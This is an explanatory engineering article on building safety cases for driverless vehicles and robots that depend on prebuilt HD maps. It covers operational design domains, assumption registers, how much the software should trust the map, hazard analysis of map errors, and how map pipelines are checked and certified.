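# Safety cases for AI systems that rely on prebuilt maps and other knowledge of their environment fixed in advance

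## Safety cases and knowledge fixed before deployment

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. British nuclear operators have prepared safety cases since the 1960s, and the offshore oil, rail and defence industries adopted the practice later. Developers of automated driving systems (ADSs) now write them too. An ADS is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task without a human driver watching. Many of these systems, and many mobile robots, depend on knowledge that their developers fixed before deployment: a detailed map, a list of the conditions the machine may encounter, and models trained on past data. Their safety cases have to show that this knowledge is good enough to act on, and that the machine still operates safely when some of it is wrong.

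Suppose a driverless car approaches a junction that its developer surveyed in March. The stored map shows the right-hand lane running straight on. In May a road crew built a kerb across that lane to widen the pavement, then removed its cones, and nobody told the developer. The car's software works out its position correctly, because the buildings and lamp posts have not moved, and it plans a path down the right-hand lane and into the kerb. Whether the car brakes depends on whether its sensors detect the low strip of new concrete in time, and on how much weight the software gives the sensor data relative to the map.

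### Three kinds of fixed knowledge

The car's fixed knowledge is the information about its environment that it has at the start and cannot itself revise in operation. The lane entry in the map describes a particular place, so a person with a camera can go there and check it. Here the map is outdated because it was correct when the developer made it but no longer matches the street, though the entries for the rest of the city may still be correct.

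The developer has also fixed assumptions about the kinds of conditions the car will drive in, such as road types, speeds, weather and traffic. These make up the operational design domain (ODD), which the car industry's standard ISO 21448 defines as the "specific conditions under which the system is designed to function" (quoted in Koopman and Widen, 2024, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*). The kerb breaks none of the usual conditions. The street is still a city street with a low speed limit on a dry day, so the car can be well inside its ODD and still plan a path into concrete. If the developer had written "the lane layout matches the map" into the ODD, the kerb would have put the car outside it, but the car would still need a way to detect the mismatch.

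The trained models learned general patterns from past driving data and store them as numbers called weights. A model that detects objects has no record of this junction, only what it learned from training examples about how kerbs generally look, and it may miss a kerb that is the same colour as the road beside it. Engineers cannot fix this by correcting a wrong entry, because the model has no entry for the kerb. The weakness appears only as a rate of misses over many kerbs, so checking for it takes a large sample, whereas checking the map takes a visit to the junction.

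All of this is fixed only between releases, where a release is one approved version of the software, models and map together. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, described cars that detect lasting changes, such as a new crosswalk or an extra lane, and upload the data automatically (Waymo, 2020). The rest of the fleet then receives the change, sometimes after Waymo's mapping staff have checked it. The driving software, which has machine learning at its core, also changes in regular releases, and Waymo said that it tests each one rigorously (Waymo, 2023).

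A driving system's software, map and operational design domain (ODD) can change at different times. In a recall dated 1 May 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), listed 3,791 Waymo driving systems whose software might let a car slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. Waymo was still developing the permanent remedy, but by 20 April it had tightened the weather limits in its ODD and updated the maps in every affected vehicle. A safety case written for the March combination of ODD and map would not have described the April one.

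### What a prebuilt map holds

A prebuilt map is a detailed stored model of a site or road network that the developer makes before the trip. For road vehicles the usual name is high-definition (HD) map. *High-Definition Map Generation Technologies For Autonomous Driving* (2022) traces the idea to research at Mercedes-Benz in 2010 and to the Bertha Drive, an automated-driving project of 2013, and notes that the market has no single standard structure. A common arrangement has four layers, for which *An Energy-Efficient High Definition Map Data Distribution Mechanism for Autonomous Driving* (2020) gives sizes and uses:

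| Layer | What it records | Size per mile | Functions that read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflectivity map | The road surface from above, as laser light reflects off it | Over 5 GB | Localisation |
| Elevation model | Surface height, including kerbs and the slope of ramps | 100 MB | Planning, perception |
| Lane and road model | Lanes, their boundaries and directions | 10 MB | Planning, localisation |
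| Semantic layer | Labelled features such as signs and traffic lights | 50 MB | Planning, perception |

The lane model, whose error sends the car towards the kerb, is the smallest of the four, at roughly a five-hundredth of the data.

Other schemes divide the map differently. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) describes the one used by the mapping company HERE, which has a road model, a lane model and a localisation model. *Design and Development of Autonomous Delivery Robot* (2021) describes a robot for a university campus whose map starts from an ordinary street map and adds geometry, labels and a layer of "priors", or expectations about the place. *High Definition Map Mapping and Update* (2024) covers several schemes, including a Chinese one from Tsinghua with seven layers, one of which is for moving objects. Because maps differ this much in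 what they store, anyone judging a safety case has to find out what the map in question contains before deciding what could be wrong with it.

Four driving functions use the map, and the kerb affects some of them much more than others. Localisation is working out where the vehicle is on its stored map. *Implementing a Cloud Platform for Autonomous Driving* (2017) describes a method in which the map's bottom layer is a grid of cells about 5 centimetres square, each holding the height and reflectivity of the ground. Satellite positioning and motion sensors give a first estimate of position, which the software corrects by matching each new scan from the car's lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, against the grid. In HERE's method, the vehicle recognises a landmark, such as a sign or guard rail, whose location is on the map, and measures its position from there. One new kerb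 hardly affects either method, so the car can locate itself very precisely in a lane that no longer runs through.

Perception, the detection of objects around the vehicle, uses the map as a prior, a starting expectation that live sensing adds to. The map can include fixed objects that are blocked from the sensors' view, and its sign labels give some protection when the sensors miss a sign. These benefits are a large part of why developers go to the expense of making a map. However, the car relies on the map most where its sensors are least useful, so an outdated entry does the most damage there.

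Prediction forecasts where other road users will go. It uses the shapes and connections of lanes, as *3D Point Cloud Processing and Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) explains, so at the altered junction it will forecast that the van ahead will go straight on when its driver is about to turn left. In planning, the map's road model serves mainly to choose a route and its lane model to plan the vehicle's motion along it, according to *Overview of Tools Supporting Planning for Automated Driving* (2020). Both will send the car through the closed lane. The same outdated map entry therefore affects prediction and planning, and perhaps perception as well. A safety argument that counted these functions as independent checks on one another would overstate the protection they give.

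### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

*Safety cases*, the guide that Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) provides for its inspectors, defines a claim as an assertion that the operator can show to be true with appropriate confidence, evidence as the facts that substantiate it, and an argument as the reasoning that links the two. For the car, a claim might be that it will not strike a fixed object in a mapped lane at more than walking pace. The argument might be that the map was right at the time of the survey, and that the sensors will detect any later change to the street in time for the car to stop. The evidence would be survey records for the map and track tests with unmapped obstacles for the sensors. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) distinguishes the argument from the safety case, which is the argument together with all the documents it refers to, though many engineers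 use "safety case" for the argument alone.

A defeater is a specific reason why a claim might be false or why its evidence might not support it. A kerb that the sensors cannot pick out is a defeater for the claim about fixed objects. Track tests that used only parked cars and foam blocks would be another, because they would give little reason to believe the claim is true of kerbs, even if it is.

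Some risk, called residual risk, will remain after every measure the developer takes. The standards define risk as a combination of the probability and severity of a loss, but they differ on what counts as a loss. Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 26262, the standard for malfunctions in road vehicles, covers only harm to people. UL 4600, the American safety standard for autonomous vehicles, also covers damage to property, animals and the environment. It applies to the vehicle's total risk, whereas ISO 26262 is in practice applied to one hazard at a time.

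### From nuclear licences to UL 4600

Accounts of where safety cases began differ somewhat. *Building Confidence in Scientific Computing Software Via Assurance Cases* (2019) starts with the accident at the Windscale nuclear site in the late 1950s, while *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates their first formal use to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Under the Nuclear Installations Act of that year, plants need a licence, and one of the standard licence conditions is an adequate safety case (Wilkinson, 2002, *Safety Cases*). Chemical plants came next. Regulations of 1984 required British manufacturers to submit written safety reports on major hazards, following the Flixborough explosion of 1974, which killed 28 people on the site, and the Seveso disaster in Italy two years later. In July 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and the first of the resulting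 inquiry's 106 recommendations was a safety case for every offshore installation (Thompson and Taylor, 2018, *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?*). Rail operators had to produce safety cases from 1994, after privatisation. In defence, the key document was the Ministry of Defence standard Def Stan 00-56, from which UL 4600 later took its definition of a safety case.

UL 4600 grew out of a talk Mike Wagner gave in April 2018, a month after an Uber prototype killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Wagner's company, Edge Case Research, advises developers of autonomous vehicles, and the standards body Underwriters Laboratories took up the project with him. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* reports that a panel of 31 experts approved the 281-page text, which appeared on 1 April 2020. Philip Koopman, its lead technical contributor, told the magazine, "We're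 not standardizing the product. We're standardizing the safety case." He also said that an acceptably safe vehicle would still have some losses.

### How a safety case differs from a test

A pass/fail test fixes the procedure and the threshold beforehand. The US Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards work like this for particular features of conventional cars, and Koopman and Widen consider compliance with them necessary but insufficient for safety. In a test that requires a car to stop short of a kerb of a set height, the car could pass every run because the test kerb was freshly painted or because the engineers had put it on the map. The pass would be genuine, but it would not show how the car behaves at the altered junction. In a safety case, the same result is one item of evidence, and the developer has to argue that the kerbs on the track resemble those on the street and that the car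 stops for kerbs missing from its map.

One drawback of this extra freedom is that the people who write a safety case under UL 4600 also define what "safe" means in it, which Koopman and Widen describe as giving them latitude. Conformance rests on a self-audit and an independent assessor, who may be a company employee, although Koopman encouraged developers to use an outside body. Wilkinson's list of features common to British safety case regimes includes a competent, independent regulator who can prohibit the activity. He had reason to insist on this, having found poorly run installations whose safety cases made conditions sound better than they were.

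The loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, is the standard warning about safety cases. The aircraft caught fire and crashed in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. In *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017), Haddon-Cave, the judge who led the official review of the loss, recalled that fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had not caused alarm, and that the outsourced safety case of 2004–5 had produced a large amount of paper.

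Governments are beginning to involve regulators in the safety cases of driverless vehicles. UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that a UN forum adopted the first global rules for these vehicles in June 2026. In March, Japan's representative had told the forum that the drafts relied more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring in service than on strict test methods, according to the session report published by GlobalAutoRegs. Many countries use such rules in type approval, in which an authority approves a type of vehicle before it is sold, but in the United States makers certify their own vehicles.

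### Argued at one time, relied on at another

A developer makes a safety case at release and keeps relying on it afterwards. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, distinguish a valid argument, whose premises would, if true, give enough confidence in its conclusion, from a sound one, whose premises are also true. When the crew built its kerb, the argument about the car remained valid, but its premise that the map matched the street became false, and nothing in the document changed to show it. Wagner and Carlan warn that a static safety case "quickly becomes out of date" and then gives a false sense of safety.

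Older industries have the same problem in a milder form. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a safety case to state the limits of its validity, including time periods and assumptions, and to be fully reviewed at least every ten years unless the operator has a robust reason to wait longer. That interval is tolerable partly because the operator controls the plant and most modifications go through its own change procedures, so the people who maintain the safety case know when to revisit it. But utility companies, highway departments and builders alter city streets without consulting the developer of a driverless car, and the developer often learns of a change only when one of its vehicles encounters it.

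Human operators used to handle much of this. A pilot, for example, is supposed to keep an aircraft out of conditions that its safety case never covered. Koopman and Widen argue that a vehicle with no human operator has to do this itself. It therefore needs a runtime monitor, which checks during operation whether the safety case's assumptions still hold, and a fallback, such as slowing, stopping or pulling over, for when it cannot safely continue. Both carry risks. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 incidents of robotaxis interfering with its work, and Koopman and Widen observe that such interference often happens because a vehicle has stopped when it could not handle a situation safely.

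Robotaxis have already driven onto closed roads. Koopman and Widen give the example of one that drove through a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles after more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona in which cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones (Insurance Journal, *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones*, 2026). Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), attributes the behaviour to software that failed to recognise the zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The closures were planned in advance, so somebody had the relevant facts on record before the cars reached the ramps.

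## Deciding what the system may take for granted

The car in the kerb example got into trouble because its developer relied on a fact about a street that other people were free to change. Developers can largely decide what to rely on before they write any safety argument. They define the operating conditions, list their assumptions, choose the map's role, and then work out how each kind of map error would affect the vehicle. The order is not rigid, since engineers often go back and narrow the operating conditions after a bad finding in the hazard analysis.

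Developers should decide what the system may take for granted during the concept phase. Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, report that the car industry widely treats the safety argument as something to finish at the end of development. They warn that an argument written this late tends to be built around whatever evidence already exists. A developer with good survey records for its map will then base its argument on the quality of the survey, and will not have collected data on how soon streets change after it.

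### Defining the operating conditions

A taxonomy gives the developer a ready list of conditions to include in or exclude from the ODD. The current one is ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023), which drew on an earlier British text, *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (BSI, 2020), better known as PAS 1883. BSI withdrew that text in March 2025, and *PAS 1883:2025* (BSI, 2025) is now a guide to applying the ISO standard.

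Both taxonomies sort conditions under three headings. Scenery is whatever stays in place, such as lanes, road edges, junctions and road works. Environmental conditions include weather, dust, light and radio connectivity. Dynamic elements are the traffic and the vehicle itself.

One worked example in the 2020 text allows motorways and main roads with at least two lanes, each at least 3.7 metres wide, and rules out minor roads, cobbles and gravel. Another describes a trial at Queen Elizabeth Olympic Park in London, in a space shared with pedestrians, with rain of up to 10 millimetres an hour and no potholes. A checklist is easy to fill in but cannot express a condition that depends on another, such as allowing motorways only when it is dry, so BSI also showed how to write an ODD in sentences.

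A developer who picks a broad entry accepts everything beneath it. Under the British text, allowing temporary road structures meant allowing site detours, refuse collection, road works and temporary signs, even if the developer had not considered each one. Numerical limits also need care. Rain can vary within seconds and over tens of metres, so BSI required any rainfall figure to include the interval and area it covers. A car that stays within a 10-millimetre limit taken from a radar average may still meet a much heavier burst.

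ISO separates the ODD, a specification of the system, from the target operational domain, the real conditions where the vehicle will work. It accepts that in practice no ODD will cover everything in the target domain, so it calls for an objective boundary and a fallback for when the vehicle crosses it. Neither taxonomy has a heading for the age or accuracy of the stored map, so a developer could complete every line, and list kerbs and road works as permitted conditions, without stating whether the map shows them.

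Filling in a taxonomy also does not show that the developer chose the right lines. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, address this in the opening stage of a method developed at the University of York. They call the stage operating context assurance, and it has four activities:

1. Engineers define the system's autonomous capabilities, including what it leaves to people. An office delivery robot, for example, may rely on staff to load it.
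2. They write and validate an operational domain model, the method's more general name for an ODD.
3. They describe and validate operating scenarios, which are sequences of events within that model, such as a robot and a member of staff approaching the same blind corner.
4. They assemble an argument that this operating context is sufficient to support safe operation.

Much of the difficulty is in choosing the level of detail. An office model that lists only "walls" and "doors" is too coarse if some of them are glass, because lidar may not detect them. For the driverless car, "kerbs" is probably too coarse as well, since a kerb's height and its colour contrast with the road affect whether the sensors detect it. Too much detail, however, produces more combinations than anyone can analyse.

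The argument's top claim is that the operating context completely and correctly defines the scope of safe operation. To support it, the developer has to show that the model of that context includes every element that could affect safety, in enough detail, and that the engineers have identified the relevant scenarios. Expert review, simulation and field data supply the evidence. Completeness is hard to justify, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street. They ask instead for confidence that as few as possible are missing. Their method also covers only the work done before deployment, so it doesn't check whether the operating context remains adequate afterwards.

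### The register of assumptions

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to make the assumptions behind the operating context explicit. An assumption register does this fact by fact. For the car at the altered junction it might begin as follows, with illustrative figures:

| Fact assumed | Source | Who keeps it true | How long it holds | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lane layout matches the map | Survey in March, later fleet reports | The map team, but road crews can change the street without notice | Unknown; one night's work can end it | The car plans a path into a kerb or an oncoming lane |
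| Rain stays below 10 mm an hour | Forecasts, radar, the car's sensors | Nobody; the developer can only withdraw cars | Minutes to hours | Sensor range and tyre grip fall below the tested values |
| The sensors detect a 10 cm kerb at 15 metres | Tests of this release | The test team | Until the next release, or until builders use a new kind of kerb | The car brakes too late |
| Mapped buildings and posts are still standing | Survey | Their owners | Usually years | The car may place itself in the wrong lane |
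| Lit streets without signs have the default speed limit | Traffic law | The legislature | Years, with public notice | The car speeds on every such street |

What the developer has to build depends largely on who keeps each fact true, as listed in the third column. If the developer's own staff do, company procedures can protect the fact. If a highway authority does, the developer can ask for notice of changes but may not get it. If nobody does, either the design has to tolerate the fact being false or a runtime monitor has to detect that it is. Each entry in the last column is a defeater that the safety case will have to answer.

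The rows differ in how much goes wrong at once. A moved kerb misleads cars at one junction. When Wales cut its default limit on lit streets from 30 to 20 mph in 2023, a stored default of 30 mph became wrong across the country on the same day, though with ample warning. A release with a weak kerb detector puts the fault in every car in the fleet.

A register of assumptions is of little use if nobody checks it against what happens in service. The *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023), from the British vehicle-engineering company HORIBA MIRA, includes a monitoring phase in which operators collect in-service data to validate the safety case's assumptions. For the lane-layout row, the useful data would be how often the cars detect a layout that differs from the map, and how long after the survey they detect it.

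### What role the map should play

The register records that a fact comes from the map, but the developer still has to decide how far the software should trust it.

When the map is the only source for a fact, the software acts on the map entry without checking it against the sensors. The planner that *SafePlanner* (2026) tested works this way for lane width. It reads the width from the HD map, 3.5 metres in one of the failures found, and applies a buffer of 0.3 metres when it works out whether the car can change lanes. This is simple to argue for because people can inspect each entry. Some facts, such as a default speed limit, may also not be visible from the road. But the safety case then depends on the map being right and on news of changes arriving quickly. If a crew repainted that lane at 3.2 metres, the error would use up the whole buffer, and the planner could not detect it.

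Instead of taking the map for granted, a developer can have the software compare it with what live sensing detects. Agreement is good evidence if the two sources are independent, but a perception system that uses the map as its prior will tend to agree with it. If the sources differ, at least one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. Slowing or stopping whenever they differ would protect the car from a kerb built after the map was made. However, the car would also slow or stop whenever a parked lorry hid a lane line, and frequent stops endanger the traffic behind and obstruct emergency crews.

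The system can also treat the map as a hint that live sensor data may override. This suits streets that change often and makes the system less dependent on map upkeep. *Online Mapping for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes people annotating road geometry by hand to centimetre accuracy, and calls reliably detecting every local change an open problem.

However, live sensing cannot override the hint when something blocks the sensors' view. *Stability Under Scrutiny* (2025) examined software that builds a map live from sensor data. In one case, which closely resembles the kerb example, three vehicles ahead hid the road boundary, and the car planned a straight path that would have hit the kerb. In another, the predicted boundary vanished for a single frame, and the car began a manoeuvre that it then abandoned.

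Learned systems that treat the map as a hint may also fail to overrule it when they should. *NavMapFusion* (2025) combined live sensing with an ordinary navigation map and sometimes omitted road elements that its sensors could detect, because the map lacked them. When the researchers randomly deleted more than about 70% of the map's lines, the system did worse than with no map. Deleting some lines during training made the decline more gradual. These numbers do not carry over directly to outdated HD maps, because HD maps are much more detailed and roadworks change one junction rather than random lines across the map. *M3TR* (2024) comes closer by using outdated HD maps with realistic changes, such as a new cycle lane or a blocked lane. However, real changes are rare in public datasets and lack detailed labels, so researchers have to create outdated maps artificially. Public evidence that a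 system overrules an old map in the right cases is therefore fairly limited.

Developers can treat map entries differently depending on what they tell the car. An entry that restricts the car, such as a stop sign, can stay in force when the sensors detect no sign, because a lorry may be hiding it. An entry that permits something, such as a lane running straight on, should be overridden as soon as the sensors detect an obstacle. Keeping restrictions in force also creates a risk, because the car will sometimes brake for a sign that the council has removed while another driver is close behind.

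### How developers describe their choice

Waymo comes closest to treating the map as a hint. Its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the HD map a "prior" and another input alongside the sensors, especially helpful in poor visibility and on complex roads. It also says that maps give the company a head start on validation, so that it can carry passengers without a driver from its first trip in a new area. In 2020 Waymo wrote that its perception system could recognise road closures and construction zones missing from the map, but its June 2026 recall over closed freeway ramps has weakened that claim. The map is more than a hint for localisation, because Waymo relies on it to find each car's exact position.

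Waymo also has a separate validation layer that checks every planned path against physical limits and traffic laws. The company does not explain where this layer gets its lane information. If it uses the same lane model as the planner, an error in that model could lead the planner to propose a path into the kerb and the validation layer to approve it.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, also depends on maps, though its safety documents don't reveal this. A job posting, Zoox's *Software Engineer* (2026), calls HD maps "foundational" and describes continuous updating. Another, Zoox's *Software Engineer*, for a role in road network tools, refers to the road network content "our vehicles use to drive". In Dallas and Phoenix, the company planned to start with manual mapping before testing autonomously with a safety driver, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon’s Zoox to Launch Command Hub in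 Arizona, Expand Testing* (2026).

In August 2026 Zoox (2026) published an account of its safety case that lists localisation as one of five software functions and describes an extra collision check with its own perception system. This second system should help with the kerb if it can detect low concrete. But the account does not mention the map, so an outside reader cannot tell what Zoox assumes about it. Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026) cautions that the framework reflects the company's own methods and assumptions and is not an independent certification.

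Tesla and the British developer Wayve build systems that drive with little or no detailed map. These systems can enter a new street without waiting for a survey, and they have no stored lanes that can go out of date. Comparing them with map-based systems by mileage is difficult, because miles with a responsible driver are weak evidence of what a car does when its expectations are wrong and nobody corrects it. The engineering newsletter ByteByteGo reports that Waymo had driven 220.6 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of March 2026. It reports that Tesla's cars in the United States cover more than 30 billion miles a year, almost all with a driver who remains responsible, and that Tesla's driverless service is much smaller.

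A system without a map still has fixed knowledge. Its weights encode expectations about how lanes continue across a junction and what signs look like. It also needs an ODD, and Wayve, which develops such systems, sat on the steering group for the 2020 British ODD taxonomy. At the altered junction, a car without a map would have no stored lane to follow into the kerb, but it might infer the same lane from old paint. Its register would have no lane-layout row, but the developer would need much stronger evidence for the detection row.

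### Working out what each map error would do

ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise although nothing has broken, such as those caused by an outdated map. The standard divides situations by whether the developer has identified them and whether the system handles them safely. Known safe situations need evidence that they are safe, and known unsafe ones need a design change or a tighter ODD. Unknown unsafe situations are the most troublesome because nobody has prepared a countermeasure, so the developer has to search for them through testing and road data. Unknown safe situations do no harm. Over time the developer tries to shrink both unsafe groups.

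With maps, it helps to separate the kind of situation from the place where it occurs. Before the road crew arrived, the developer could know that builders sometimes put kerbs across mapped lanes, and could test for it, but could not know that this would happen at one particular junction in May. Hazard analysis can cover the kind of situation, while monitoring and map updates are needed to find the place. Sometimes a single event reveals the kind of situation. Zoox's recall in July 2026 over driving near active fires followed the only such event the company had experienced, according to its filing with NHTSA (2026).

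Zoox lists several standard methods for this analysis. Failure modes and effects analysis works forward from a fault, such as a missing sign in the map, to its consequences. Fault tree analysis works backward from a collision to the combinations of faults that could produce it. System-theoretic process analysis looks for unsafe commands, including those a system might give even when none of its parts are broken.

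Hawkins and colleagues describe a hazardous scenario as a decision by the system combined with an operating scenario and a state of the environment. To judge whether a wrong entry is dangerous, the analyst therefore has to ask what the car would do with it, and in what traffic. The table below applies this to five map errors. Severity is the worst credible result, on the three levels that Zoox uses: collision, injury and fatality.

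| Map error | Cause | Effect | Severity | Countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing stop sign | The council put up the sign after the survey, or an annotator missed it | The car enters the junction without stopping, across traffic with priority | Fatality | Look for signs at every junction; stop if either the map or the sensors show one |
| Shifted lane boundary | A crew repainted the road after resurfacing | The car follows the old centre line and straddles two lanes | Injury; fatality if the next lane is oncoming | Measure lane position and width live; slow down when they differ from the map |
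| Missing hard road edge | Builders added a kerb, or the survey missed a low one | The car strikes the kerb or mounts the pavement | Injury; fatality if it hits a pedestrian | Detect changes in height without using the map; limit speed to the distance at which detection is reliable |
| Wrong speed limit | The authority changed the limit, or the map has it on the wrong stretch | The car drives too fast to stop for a pedestrian, or much slower than the traffic around it | Fatality | Use the lower of the mapped limit and the limit on the sign; obtain changes from the authority |
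| Unmapped construction zone | Work began after the last map update | The car enters a closed lane with workers or a trench in it | Fatality | Detect cones, barriers and workers; stop before the zone; take in permit data; warn the fleet |

Almost any map error can kill somebody in bad enough circumstances, so the ratings in the severity column differ little. Priorities will depend more on how often each error occurs and how often the sensors make up for it. Even a small numerical error deserves attention. If the map gives a limit of 30 mph for a 20 mph street, a car driving at the mapped limit has 2.25 times the kinetic energy it would have at the correct one.

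Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and Schnelle (2023), writing about Waymo's safety case, tie residual risk to specific categories of hazard, including architectural and behavioural ones. Map errors belong in more than one category, because whether two functions read the same lane model is an architectural question, while what the car does when the lane turns out to be blocked is a behavioural one. A developer who lists the map under only one category is likely to miss one of these problems.

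All five countermeasures rely at least partly on the sensors detecting something the map lacks, so the developer has to return to the register's figure for kerb detection. A car travelling at speed v that brakes at a deceleration a after a delay t needs a distance of vt + v²/(2a) to stop. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in about 9 metres from 30 km/h and about 23 metres from 50 km/h. If the sensors reliably detect a 10-centimetre kerb at only 15 metres, the car can stop in time from at most about 39 km/h. On a wet road where braking falls to 3 metres per second squared, that limit drops to about 31 km/h, even if rain does not shorten the sensors' range. The developer then has to improve the detector, lower the car's speed on streets where kerbs may have moved, or exclude those streets from the ODD.

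## Building and certifying the map

A car that depends on its sensors to notice every changed kerb has to drive slowly, so developers work hard to make the map correct at release. They also have to show others that it is correct, and the certificates that mapping companies publish help less with this than their names suggest.

### From the survey to the car

Several companies may handle a map before a car uses it. In the process described by Kuhn (2023) in *Reliable and safe HD maps for automated driving*, a presentation for the car-software company Elektrobit, sensor data comes from both the mapping company's vehicles and the carmaker's own cars, third parties supply other data, and the carmaker does some of the processing. The company that introduces an error may therefore not be the one that checks for it. The table traces the March survey data from the junction to the car, though in practice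 companies merge or repeat some steps.

| Step | What happens | Typical error | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | A survey vehicle records lidar scans, images and its own position | A parked lorry hides a kerb or a sign | Look for gaps in the scans and drive those stretches again |
| Alignment | Software joins several passes into one model | One kerb appears twice, or in the wrong place | Compare overlapping passes, and points that a surveyor measured separately |
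| Feature extraction | Software turns the scans into lanes, kerbs and signs | It takes a tar seam for a lane line | Run a second detector and send disagreements to a person |
| Human correction | Annotators fix and label the result | Somebody assigns a traffic light to the wrong lane | A second annotator labels a sample without seeing the first version |
| Validation | Engineers test the map against rules and against the road | An error breaks no rule | Drive the route with a safety driver and separate sensors |
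| Signing | A responsible person approves one version and adds a digital signature | The approved file is an earlier draft | Compare the file's digital fingerprint with the one in the validation report |
| Delivery | A server sends the map to the cars | The download stops halfway | Recompute the check value, and keep the old map until the new one is complete |
| Activation | The car switches to the new map | The map does not suit the car's software release | Compare version numbers, and switch only while the car is parked |

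Alignment errors are easy to miss. The survey vehicle measures everything relative to itself, so an error in its estimated position shifts every kerb it scanned from there. Satellite positioning is poor between tall buildings, and the motion sensors that fill the gaps drift. The software computes the path that best fits the satellite fixes, the motion data and the overlap between scans, then calculates how much disagreement remains. A large remainder indicates a bad stretch, but a small one shows only that the passes agree with each other, which they would also do if the whole street were mapped 40 centimetres too far east.

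Finding the source of an error can also be difficult. He, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) observe in *Geo-Data-Driven HD Map Generation Workflow with Integrated Reference-Free Constraint-Based Verification* that conventional mapping programs often solve for everything in one calculation and keep no intermediate results that a person could inspect. An engineer who finds a misplaced kerb can't easily tell whether the alignment or the feature extraction caused the error.

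The checks need some independence from the work they check. EUROCONTROL (2018), the European air traffic organisation, grades tools and written procedures for aviation data by how much people rely on them. Reliance is "sole" if nothing else would catch a tool's errors, "major" if one independent check would, and "minor" if at least two would. Greater reliance requires more evidence that the tool works. For some tasks EUROCONTROL also requires a qualified colleague, or a separate department, to do the checking. By this standard, an annotator who sees the software's suggested kerb line before judging it is probably not a fully independent check, because people tend to accept plausible suggestions.

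Checks that a map was copied correctly are much stronger than checks that its content is correct. The international rules for aeronautical information, in the edition that Kosovo's Civil Aviation Authority (2015) publishes, require a 32-bit cyclic redundancy check on electronic data sets. A program calculates a number from the whole file, and the receiver recalculates it and rejects the file if the two numbers differ. Random corruption has roughly a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of leaving the number unchanged. But an attacker could change the file and calculate a matching number, so a map that a car downloads also needs a signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce.

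Neither method works when data is converted to another format, because the conversion legitimately changes the file. For flight-planning software, Australia's military aviation safety authority (DASA) instead suggests converting the data back and comparing it with the original, or having an independent component repeat the conversion.

### Measuring map quality

ISO 19157, the international standard for geographic data quality, has separate measures for aspects of quality such as positional accuracy, completeness, logical consistency and quality over time, including whether the data are up to date. Aviation adds integrity to this list. A single overall score would be of little use in a safety case because each kind of error needs a different remedy.

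Positional accuracy is how close a mapped object is to its real position. If the stored kerb line is 12 centimetres too far out, the car has 12 centimetres less room than it calculates, and the developer has to allow for this in the car's sideways margin. Suppliers often state accuracy at a confidence level, and the aviation rules use 95%. A map accurate to 10 centimetres at 95% can have an error above 10 centimetres at one point in twenty, with no limit on the size of that error. The effect of an error also depends on how the car locates itself. If the whole junction is mapped 40 centimetres too far east, a car that relies on satellite positioning would be 40 centimetres out, but one that locates itself from mapped lamp posts is hardly affected, because the lamp posts and the lane have shifted together.

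Completeness covers both objects missing from the map and mapped objects that are not on the street. Counting the missing signs would require a full list of the real ones, but two teams working independently can estimate the number. Suppose one team finds 90 signs, the other finds 80, and 72 are on both lists. The second team found 80% of the first team's signs, so it probably found about 80% of all the signs, which puts the total at about 100. The two lists together contain 98 signs, so about two are on neither. This estimate will be too low if both teams used the same images and a lorry hid a sign in them. TomTom's *How do HD maps support autonomous driving safety?* argues that a complete map needs survey vehicles, community input and data from ordinary cars' sensors, which would help because these sources are less likely to miss the same things.

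Logical consistency is agreement within the map. For example, if a lane's list of following lanes includes the lane itself, a program can detect the error without any information about the street.

Currency means that an entry still matches the world, as the lane entry at the junction did in March but not in May. A supplier can give the date when somebody last confirmed each entry, but the developer also needs to know how quickly streets of that kind change to judge the risk that the entry is out of date.

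Under the international definition that EUROCONTROL quotes, an entry has integrity if it has not been lost or altered, by accident or without authority, since it was created or properly amended. One flipped bit can turn a stored speed limit of 20 into 52. The outdated lane entry still has integrity, because the file contains exactly what the surveyor recorded.

### Checking a map without a better map

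Engineers usually measure a map's accuracy or completeness by comparing it with a better map or with a dense set of lidar scans. Such references are expensive, and He and colleagues point out that an HD map has no true reference except the physical world. Rule-based verification needs no reference. Engineers write rules that any sound map must satisfy, such as "every lane boundary has at least two different points", and a program tests every lane and lists the ones that break a rule.

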